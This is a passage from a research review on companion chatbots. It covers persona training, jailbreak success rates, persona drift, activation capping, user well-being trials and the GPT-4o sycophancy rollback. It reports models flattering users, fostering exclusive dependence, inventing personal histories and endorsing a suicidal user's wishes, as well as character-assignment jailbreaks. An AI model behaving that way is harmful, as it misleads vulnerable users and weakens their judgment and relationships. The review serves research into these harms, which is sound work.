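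The training objectives gave similar results at 25,000 to 50,000 tokens. Their results differed at 200,000 tokens and above, where attack success rose fastest with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the method used in the open character training described earlier. The Oxford warmth data probably contains several hundred thousand tokens, so persona training can easily reach this range.

The objective with the lowest attack success at large budgets was ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which combines imitation with a comparison between a preferred reply *c* and a rejected reply *r*. As the paper writes it, training tries to reduce

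*L*<sub>imitation</sub> − λ log σ( log *P*(*c*) − log *P*(*r*) )

On math problems with 800,000 tokens, ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% but solved only 60.0% of the problems. Inoculation prompting had an attack success rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5%. This method adds explicit requests for bad behavior to some training prompts so that the model ties that behavior to being asked.

The paper's averages don't fully support its conclusion that the training objective becomes a main driver of security. Averaged across all training budgets, attack success on the math task was 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning, 6.8% for ORPO and 11.5% for training with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the highest of the six objectives. On the other three tasks, the differences were within the margins of error. ORPO also had an advantage because the researchers used unsafe replies as its rejected examples. DPO had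 the same advantage and did worse, so the unsafe examples can't fully explain ORPO's result.

Vennemeyer and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 and applied it to every example, whereas SaRFT applied it to selected ones, so the penalty's poor results here do not contradict SaRFT's. The penalty did keep the model's personality stable. After 400,000 tokens or more of math training, supervised fine-tuning made Llama more likely to endorse narcissistic, manipulative and callous statements, while ORPO and the penalty produced no measurable change. Unwanted traits could therefore appear in a companion model even when the training data has nothing to do with personality.

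### Personas that strengthen refusals

Persona training can also make a model safer. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained models to play a kind, polite and honest person with firm principles. Most of the training data was the character's answers to personality and values questionnaires, and 240 examples showed the character refusing harmful requests. They trained a comparison model on ordinary conversations and plain refusals of the same 240 requests.

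In models without assistant training, the role usually worked better than plain refusals. Average attack success was 8.7% with the role and 15.3% without it for Llama-3.1-8B, and 1.8% and 7.7% for Gemma2-2B, but there was no real difference for Qwen2.5-3B. The two models with assistant training gained less, and plain refusals worked slightly better than the role for both. On a harder attack, the role raised average success against the assistant version of Qwen2.5-3B from 22.5% to 28.6%. Most companion developers start from a model with assistant training, so these less favorable results are the relevant ones for them.

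A persona set by a prompt can also protect a model against attack. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on a jailbreak test from 53.2% to 70.9%, though few people would want that persona in a companion. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that training on personality statements under deliberately difficult conditions improved safety without using any harmful examples.

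The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (September 2026) provides the most recent evidence on role-play itself. The role-play data included refusals of high-risk requests. After supervised fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score on adversarial conversations rose from 42.5 to 73.5, and its scores on political and sexual content also rose. This is the opposite of what happened to Zhao and colleagues' characters, and it suggests that role-play training need not weaken refusals if the characters sometimes refuse. However, the same training significantly damaged the model's general ability to carry out tasks as an agent.

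As with the saboteur persona described earlier, MMLU scores may not reveal a loss of security. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training models on malicious characters barely changed their MMLU scores, even though they behaved much worse afterward.

None of these studies trained a persona into one of the leading commercial models of 2026. The largest model in any of them is GPT-4o, from 2024, which the Oxford team tested only on plain requests. Newer models may start with stronger safeguards, but it is not yet clear how well those survive persona training.

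## Drift from the intended persona in long conversations

Most of the tests described so far give a model one message and grade one reply. Companion users talk to the same character for hours and come back for months, so a model that keeps to its persona in the first reply may not do so in the hundredth. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for gradual movement away from the intended persona during a conversation.

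A companion can lose its persona, as when a sarcastic pirate starts answering like a customer service agent. It can also keep the persona but stop following standards such as honesty about medicine. In an example from *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025), a model correctly states that vaccines don't cause autism. Three turns later the user insists that they do, and the model replies in the same voice that the user may be right. Users will probably notice a lost persona, but they may welcome a companion that has stopped contradicting them.

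### Characters that fade

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. One proposed cause is that the model attends less to its system prompt as the conversation gets longer.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) followed personas for much longer. Seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters in dialogues of over 100 rounds. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut.

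The models drifted from their assigned characters both in interviews and in conversations where the user wanted help, and they drifted faster in the latter. Their personality scores moved toward those of the same model with no character. They also refused more unsafe requests. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, answered a question about causing pain with violent advice at the start and refused it after 102 rounds. A developer who tracked only refusals would have seen an improvement and missed the loss of character. In interviews, the models also refused more harmless requests, including one about staging a massacre for a TV show. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted.

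In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models replayed forty stories as the characters in them. The characters stayed recognizable, but the replays moved away from the original stories because the models' default behavior limited what the characters would do. Checking only whether a character still sounds right would not detect this drift.

### Measuring drift

Researchers can have AI judges rate each reply for style and consistency, or fill in a personality questionnaire about the character at regular intervals. A cheaper method is to ask the same probe question early and late and compare the answers. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *A*<sub>0</sub> is the answer before the conversation, *A*<sub>t</sub> is the answer at turn *t*, and *E* is the embedding, then

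drift at turn *t* = 1 − cos( *E*(*A*<sub>0</sub>), *E*(*A*<sub>t</sub>) )

If the two lists point in the same direction, the drift is 0.

Suppose a developer asks a companion two questions before a conversation and again after 100 turns. This example uses embeddings of three numbers, though real ones have hundreds or more. Each embedding below is a vector of length 1, so the cosine of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

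| Probe question | Early answer | Late answer | Cosine | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How would you describe yourself? | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Can I stop my tablets now that I feel better? | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The companion describes itself much as it did before, but its medical advice has changed. Questions about its personality alone would not have revealed this more dangerous change.

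A drift of 0.04 in embedding distance means very little if two early answers to the same question are already 0.03 apart by chance. Embeddings can also place "keep taking them" and "stop taking them" close together because the sentences share most of their words, so someone still has to mark medical answers right or wrong.

Luo and Laban applied the measure to simulated people seeking advice, not to companions. They reduced drift without training by labeling each earlier message, from the model's point of view, as its own or its partner's.

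### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in the model's activations. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and swarm, with five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which made 1,200 replies per role. It also answered them as its ordinary self.
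3. An AI judge sorted the replies by how fully the model had taken on the role, and the researchers discarded those in which it had not.
4. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies, so that each role became a point in the model's numerical space. A role that the model sometimes played fully and sometimes only partly could have two points.
5. They ran a principal component analysis on the points. This finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on.

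Between 4 and 19 of these directions, or components, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The leading component was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end of this component, but nearer the middle on the others.

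The largest difference among a model's characters therefore seems to be how much each resembles the assistant. To measure this directly, the researchers defined the Assistant Axis as

*v* = *h̄*<sub>assistant</sub> − *h̄*<sub>roles</sub>

Like a persona vector, the axis is a difference between activations, in this case those of the default assistant and those of the roles that the model played fully. The model's position on the axis at any moment is *h* · *v*, where *h* is its current activation and *v* is the axis direction, scaled to length 1.

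Much of the axis exists before assistant training. When the researchers pushed two base models toward the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants.

### Subjects that move a model

Lu and colleagues then had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users in conversations with the three models being tested, which had no system prompt. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed within the assistant's normal range in conversations about coding and writing. They moved far away from that range in therapy-like conversations and philosophical talk about AI, whichever model played the user.

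Much of the drift was immediate. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis. Painful disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience pushed it away from the assistant persona, while practical requests brought it back. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of insider information. After several ordinary questions about trading, it returned to the assistant's range and refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. A companion's user may spend a whole evening on painful subjects without making a practical request that would bring the model back.

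Distance from the assistant persona is a risk factor for harmful answers, but it isn't harmful in itself. When the researchers gave models a role and then asked a harmful question, this distance correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Activation capping

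To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor, τ, on the model's position and corrected any activation that fell below it:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min( *h* · *v* − τ, 0 )

Suppose the floor is 10. At position 6, the minimum is 6 − 10 = −4, so the formula adds 4 units of *v* and brings the model back to 10. At position 12, the minimum is 0, so nothing changes. This method is called activation capping, although here it sets a lower limit.

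The floor for capping was the 25th percentile of positions in the role-play data, roughly where a typical assistant reply falls. Capping covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful character, it cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

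That is a large benefit, but these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89% of the time without capping, so roughly a quarter to a third would still produce harmful replies after a 60% cut. The researchers also chose the setting by comparing many settings on the same kinds of test, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

Their case studies are closer to companionship. A simulated user told Qwen they would never talk to anyone else, and Qwen's reply promised to be with them forever. Llama's replies endorsed another simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, both models stayed supportive but suggested contact with other people, and Llama treated the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress. The researchers selected these few conversations, and they don't claim that the capped replies were the best possible. They have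 not tested capping on leading commercial models or on models that reason before answering.

### Capping a companion

Lu and colleagues treat the default assistant as the persona a model should keep. A companion's developer deliberately gives the model a different one, and in Gemma "romantic" was one of the five roles furthest from the assistant on the leading component. Nobody appears to have tested capping on a companion persona, so its effects there can only be inferred.

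A floor set for the assistant could make a companion safer but blander, so that it sounds like a polite consultant when the user most wants a devoted partner. But it might lose less than that, since capped Qwen still accepted the insider-trading role while refusing the unethical requests or suggesting legal alternatives. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) found that role-play personas in Gemma-3-4B keep many of the assistant's internal features, whereas characters in stories the model writes do not, and confirmed its key findings on Llama-3.1-8B. A cap might therefore preserve part of a persona. The paper also found that strong emotion from the user can trigger a theatrical, immersed state even in the plain assistant, immediately in Gemma and over several turns in Llama.

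A developer could instead measure the companion's own range in conversations that reviewers had approved, and use that range to set the floor. This would keep more of the character, but position on a single axis doesn't distinguish a benevolent character from a malevolent one, so the developer would probably also need to monitor a direction for the specific harm, such as encouraging isolation.

The direction of drift may also depend on the type of conversation. In the long role-play dialogues, characters drifted back toward the assistant persona in response to practical requests, while the assistants Lu and colleagues studied drifted away from it during emotional talk. A companion could therefore drift in both directions in one evening if a user asks for help with a tax form and then talks about a divorce.

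### Drift in newer models

The broadest evidence on recent models comes from a programming session. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, tested 23 models on a real coding session of 1,242 user turns. They copied the session at 12 points and, in each copy, asked the model to set the code aside and answer a personal question, such as what its favorite programming language is. They then discarded the copy so that the questions could not affect the original session. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept the cautious manner of an assistant, which usually means saying that it has no preferences.

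For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. The drift gap is

Δ = average score after filler − average score after the real session

The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. It usually appeared early instead of growing with the session. Compaction, which replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary, didn't reliably remove it. An extension in September 2026 found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between.

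The size of these gaps depends heavily on the judge. When the researchers extended the study to 57 sessions and five AI judges, the judges disagreed on whether the average gap was positive, though they broadly agreed on which models drifted more. Naming Python as a favorite language is also a harmless lapse, and a companion character should have favorites. The study is good evidence that long contexts can change a recent model's manner, but it provides little evidence that they also lower the model's standards.

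These results seem to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model close to the assistant persona. The findings probably differ because Lu and colleagues measured models during coding, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with a personal question.

A single short exchange reminding the model that it is an AI assistant brought scores back to near the maximum in almost all the models. For a companion, that particular reminder would defeat the purpose. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested reminders that restore an assigned character. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Every four turns, four AI judges who had not seen the persona filled in a symptom questionnaire. Compared with no reminder, the rate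 of drift fell by:

- 22 to 27% with a two-sentence reminder of the persona
- 35 to 38% with the whole persona description repeated
- 87% with new instructions from another model, which had seen which symptoms had changed

None of these methods ended the drift, and sending reminders only after signs of drift worked no better than sending them on a fixed schedule. The 87% figure is probably too high, because the judges' ratings were used both to guide the instructions and to measure their success. A reminder about character can't be expected to protect honesty or safety unless it mentions them.

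### A relationship that outlasts its prompt

*Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) examines whether a model encourages the user's other relationships, which matters particularly in companions. The scale runs from 0, where a reply points the user toward other people, to 6, where it presents the model as the user's only support. Warmth doesn't affect the score, since an affectionate reply can still suggest texting a sister. When a user who feared abandonment pressured the model, one reply got full marks on a separate test of emotional security but scored 4 on this scale because it promised unconditional availability. The companion still sounded caring and steady as it moved toward encouraging dependence.

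Chen then gave small models one of two conversation histories, in which the model had either fostered dependence or kept healthy boundaries. Chen replaced the original system prompt with a generic one and continued both conversations with identical neutral messages. Behavior in the two conversations stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point index. The gap reached its full size within about six turns, and deleting the messages that caused a shift reversed it.

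Unlike prompted characters, which fade, this stance persisted. Chen attributes this to the model treating an established relationship as a fact in the conversation rather than as an instruction. If larger models behave the same way, resending the persona prompt would not repair an unhealthy relationship, and a memory feature could carry that relationship into the next session. The experiments used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and at most 36 turns. Human raters agreed well about extreme replies but hardly at all about those in the middle, so the scale is poorly suited to detecting gradual drift.

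The models also invented personal histories, such as pets or a recent breakup, in about 40% of turns when the user's messages invited them to share something. A single instruction stopped this. These inventions deceive users who don't know the companion is playing a character.

Other standards can also slip under pressure. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes a test in which simulated patients make more extreme requests as soon as a model becomes less firm. The test covers promises of zero risk, taking over a professional's role, hints of exclusivity, agreement with harmful beliefs, and statements about self-harm.

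### From one session to the next

There is little evidence on drift across many sessions. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship, covers single sessions and leaves longer relationships to future work. *Layered Observation of Persona Drift in Long-Running LLM Companions* (2026) covers about 60 days but only one companion and one user. *RealCompanion* (2026) cites a July 2026 paper on drift across sessions, *Best friends, not forever*, by Venkit and colleagues.

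The best controlled experiment, reported in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026), began with a software fault. An AI agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, suddenly began to refer to Paul as someone else. The software had sent the persona prompt when a session started but left it out when the session resumed, although the conversation history was still there.

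Fraile Navarro recreated the fault. Without the prompt, 37 of 40 sessions showed at least one failure, such as denying that the message was meant for the agent, compared with none of 20 when the prompt was included on every turn. The failures followed automated check-ins that ran before the user wrote. When the sessions instead followed a rich conversation with a person, none of 20 visibly lost the persona, so the conversation history could sustain it for a while.

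The fault was easy to miss because, in about a third of the affected sessions, the agent went back to chatting normally once the user objected. But when Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had lost the prompt who was speaking, only 1 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that had kept it. Restoring the prompt brought back the Paul persona in every session tested. Apparent drift in a companion may therefore come from a missing prompt, which a developer can detect by logging what the software sends on every turn.

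## Evidence from people who use companion systems

Studies of companion users mostly measure how people feel and rarely check whether the answers they got were right. No study appears to have counted how often users of a warmth-trained model acted on its wrong answers. Any estimate of the practical harm therefore has to combine studies of users' well-being and judgment with chat logs that show how often people send the kinds of messages warm models handle badly.

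### Loneliness and mood in randomized trials

Talking to a chatbot seems to make people feel better for a while. In a week-long experiment described in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a chat and were about 7.6 points lower after it, a bigger drop than they had predicted. However, loneliness also fell gradually in the control condition. The researchers suggest that the daily check-ins themselves may have felt caring.

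A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia found that chatting with an AI companion had no lasting effect on loneliness. Researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, chat with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal every day (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam didn't reduce loneliness any more than journaling did, although students reported less negative mood after chatting than after journaling. New students have plenty of possible friends nearby, and the study's senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, says companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly.

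In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks on either Replika, a real companion product, or word games. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships, but this measure counted both helpful and harmful impacts. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

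The most relevant trial for persona training varied the persona itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-70B along an activation direction for relationship-seeking behavior, such as humor, simulated emotion and personal disclosure. They used five settings, from very cold to very warm, and randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the five versions. Participants had short conversations with it every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics.

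In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end they were more eager to seek AI companionship in future. They did not find these versions more helpful.

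About 23% of all participants came to want the model more while liking it less, and almost twice as many (45%) came to both want and like it more. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person comes to want the model more while liking it less. Among people who also discuss personal matters, the estimate is one in 11. These findings rely on participants' own ratings over a single month, so they are not a diagnosis of addiction.

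Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of the model did not measurably differ in their effect on emotional health. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but tiny effects at this level of use. Discussing personal matters left people slightly worse off than discussing politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once suggests that the personal conversations did no harm but did not provide a benefit that the political ones did. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

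*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Use was not randomly assigned, so the cause could run the other way. People whose social lives were already shrinking may have been more likely to keep using the app. The researchers adjusted for the 63% who dropped out, but no adjustment can fully make up for the missing answers.

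### Two weeks with role-play characters

In the study by Deng and colleagues, the 102 experienced companion users talked to characters on the research platform for seven days, then stopped using it for seven days. They contributed 17,305 exchanges and 2,142 mood reports. They also completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression, at the start, after one week and after two weeks.

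The researchers sorted participants into four groups by their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Mood tended to rise during each day's session in all four groups, although the rise was not significant in the 12 people whose main problem was anxiety. Over the week of use, depression scores fell in the 23 people who had scored high on all three measures and in a "mild distress" group of ten. The anxious group's daily mood declined over the first six days.

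The most worrying result is that depression scores in the mild distress group rose again after use stopped, but the evidence for this is weak if, as seems likely, the reported *p*-value of 0.040 is wrong. The test statistic printed beside it, *Z* = 1.05, corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.29, and the reported strength of the trend also fits that *Z*. At 0.29, a change at least this large would occur by chance alone more than a quarter of the time.

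No group went without a companion for the full two weeks, so the study can't show what effect the characters had. People who start with high depression scores tend to score lower the next time, whatever they do in between. The PHQ-8 normally covers the previous two weeks, so the final answers would reflect the week of use as well as the week without it. Even a real rebound would be hard to interpret, since symptoms can also return when people stop a treatment that was helping.

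The type of character seemed to matter. Short-term mood improved in every group after conversations with mentors and supportive friends. It fell only after conversations with romantic companions, among people who had scored high on all three measures, and the fall was small and not statistically significant. Participants chose their own characters, so the difference may reflect who chooses a romantic companion.

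Deng and colleagues also ran every exchange through an automatic filter for harmful content. It flagged 24% of exchanges in the healthiest group but only 6 to 12% in the others, mostly for violence and harassment. One flagged exchange was a fantasy sword fight, so the number of flags is a poor guide to who is in danger. Rarer exchanges may deserve more attention, such as one in which a participant from the most distressed group asked Walter White, the drug dealer from *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison, and the character chose death. The answer was true to the character, but the system could not reliably distinguish a question about the story from one that was also about the user.

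### Advice that people like to hear

One user interviewed by Deng and colleagues took comfort when a character, who had heard only one side of an argument, said the user was less wrong than a friend had claimed. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, tested how such approval affects people's judgment.

They first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, thousands of requests for personal advice. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. The figure matches the average of a 48% gap on general advice questions and a 51% gap on Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. The human approval rate for those posts is zero by definition, so the 51% gap can't be a relative increase. On this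 reading, the models approved in about 87% of general advice cases, compared with 39% for people.

Three experiments with 2,405 US participants then compared replies that approved of the user's actions with replies that disapproved. The table shows how participants who received approval differed from those who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
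|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from an AI or a person | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict from their own past, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The live chat was the most realistic experiment and had the smallest effects. The 10% fall in willingness to make amends was about half a point on a seven-point scale. In participants' letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

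The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, not from flattery making them less so. The researchers also measured intentions after one conversation, not whether anyone later apologized.

In Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants rated the flattering models' replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to those models. They also judged the flattering and critical models equally objective, so users can't be relied on to notice flattery.

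Data from real use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed feedback on Claude conversations and found that those that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions received higher approval ratings than average. However, the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that ratings from a first conversation overstate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model later.

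*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found about as many positive reactions (9.96%) as serious concerns (9.46%) in online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some users credited validation with real improvements in their mental health. Users know whether a flattering reply helped them through a bad night, though they may not be the best judges of whether it was good advice.

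In the *Science* study, a warm, humanlike tone did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Both depended on whether the reply approved of their actions. A kind companion that tells users when they are wrong may therefore avoid this harm. The Oxford team's early results on personal advice suggest that warmth fine-tuning also makes a model more approving. If so, the harm would come from the approval rather than the kind tone.

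### When a familiar persona changes

Developers can make a companion less agreeable after release, but its users may experience the change as a loss. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than the model before it.

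The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "suicide".

These figures measure what people wrote, not clinical depression. Reddit users are also more likely to be heavy users, and those who didn't mind an update had less reason to post about it. The study is good evidence that some people grieve for a lost persona, but it can't show what share of all users do.

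De Freitas says attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient, and does not consider it a problem in itself. The danger is that a company can take the persona away. A developer who discovers after release that a warm persona misleads people must either leave the errors in place or change the persona and distress the users most attached to it.

### How often the risky message occurs

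In the Oxford experiment, accuracy fell most when a user expressed a feeling and a false belief while asking a factual question. No chat-log study appears to have counted how often this combination occurs, but some have measured parts of it.

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, measured the emotional part of ChatGPT use. They collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people who also completed the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire. The table shows the average share of each person's conversations on three subjects.

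| Subject | Below the threshold for moderate depression | At or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Openly emotional conversations are a small part of ordinary ChatGPT use, even among people with more symptoms. ChatGPT was not reliably more sycophantic toward those people once the researchers adjusted for topic, model and other factors. It pointed them toward professional help about as often as it did others (16.9% against 16.0% of relevant conversations). An AI model labeled the conversations, and the researchers did not validate its labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

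The closest evidence on false beliefs comes from *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025), a study of 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots. About 23% of messages asking about treatment were leading questions, such as whether a particular drug would work for the user's condition. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of these questions, and both judged the suggested treatment inappropriate in 18 (24%). Multiplying the two shares suggests that about 5.5% of messages asking about treatment assume an unsuitable treatment.

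Only 1.99% of the conversations contained disagreement or negative emotion from the user. If emotion and leading questions were unrelated, about one treatment question in 1,000 would combine them. The share would be higher if frightened people are more likely to ask leading questions, as they may be. If every user were upset, it would be 5.5%, the share of treatment questions that are leading, so the rough range is 0.1% to 5.5%.

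The Oxford results show how much this range matters. Let *f* be the share of questions that combine a feeling and a false belief. Warmth training widened the average gap in error rates by 6.8 points on plain questions and by 12.1 points on questions with both additions. If all other questions behave like plain ones, the number of additional wrong answers per 100 questions is

6.8 × (1 − *f*) + 12.1 × *f*

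This comes to 6.8 when *f* is 0.1% and 7.1 when it is 5.5%. Most of the additional errors would therefore come from ordinary questions. But if Shi and colleagues are right that better training data can remove the loss of accuracy on ordinary questions, the first term disappears. Warmth would then add between 0.01 and 0.7 wrong answers per 100, and the total would depend almost entirely on how often people send the risky message.

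This calculation uses models from 2024 and conversations with general chatbots. Companion users probably express sadness much more often, and sadness alone widened the gap for several of the Oxford models, but they may also ask fewer factual questions. Logs from general chatbots are still relevant because, in the survey that Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, 33% of UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products, and 4% did so daily.

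Newer models may also handle these messages better. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) wrote scenarios such as one in which a frightened user has lost a job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. They tested 18 models without a special persona and checked whether any useful advice remained once they ignored the comforting sentences. In scenarios with a practical constraint, half of which also involved distress, models gave comfort or encouragement in place of useful help in 0 to 37.7% of replies, depending on the model. Stronger models generally did better. Some models had the opposite fault, offering unwanted solutions in up to 41.9% of cases where people needed only comfort. Making a companion less warm could therefore make it less useful to some users.

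Serious harm is rarer than ordinary error. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than 1 in 1,000. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The risks were higher in conversations about relationships and health. Because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, even these rates mean many conversations.

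*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) shows how severe the worst cases can be. Its 19 participants exchanged about 391,000 messages with chatbots, and about half the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, but GPT-5 also showed sycophancy. The study selected people who had already come to harm, so it can't show how common such cases are.

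Chat logs from companion platforms could narrow these estimates, but outside researchers rarely see them. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that a Carnegie Mellon team is instead using court documents and simulated conversations to find when a relationship with a chatbot becomes unhealthy. The project has not yet reported results. Its methods could reveal warning signs and help developers test a system before release, but they can't measure how common the risky message is, because court cases cover only conversations that may have gone badly wrong and researchers design what simulated users send. Companion companies could count these messages in their own logs, using privacy-preserving analysis like the one Sharma and colleagues applied to Claude.

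## What developers and laws require before release

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Four days later, the company began to withdraw it.

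The update had been through OpenAI's normal review, and most of the results looked good. No law at the time required a test that would have caught the problem. California and New York have since passed laws on companion chatbots, but these don't clearly require a company to check whether a new persona has made a model less accurate.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its review

OpenAI gave two explanations of what had changed in training. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had been adjusting the model's default personality and had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer one, published on 2 May, it explained that it trains its chat models with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that grade each reply for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and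 thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Let *P* be the score a reply gets from the main signal, *F* its score from user feedback, and *w* the weight on feedback. The total reward is

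*R* = (1 − *w*)*P* + *wF*

OpenAI did not publish its weights, so these numbers are invented:

| Reply | *P* | *F* | *R* when *w* = 0.20 | *R* when *w* = 0.35 | *R* when *w* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
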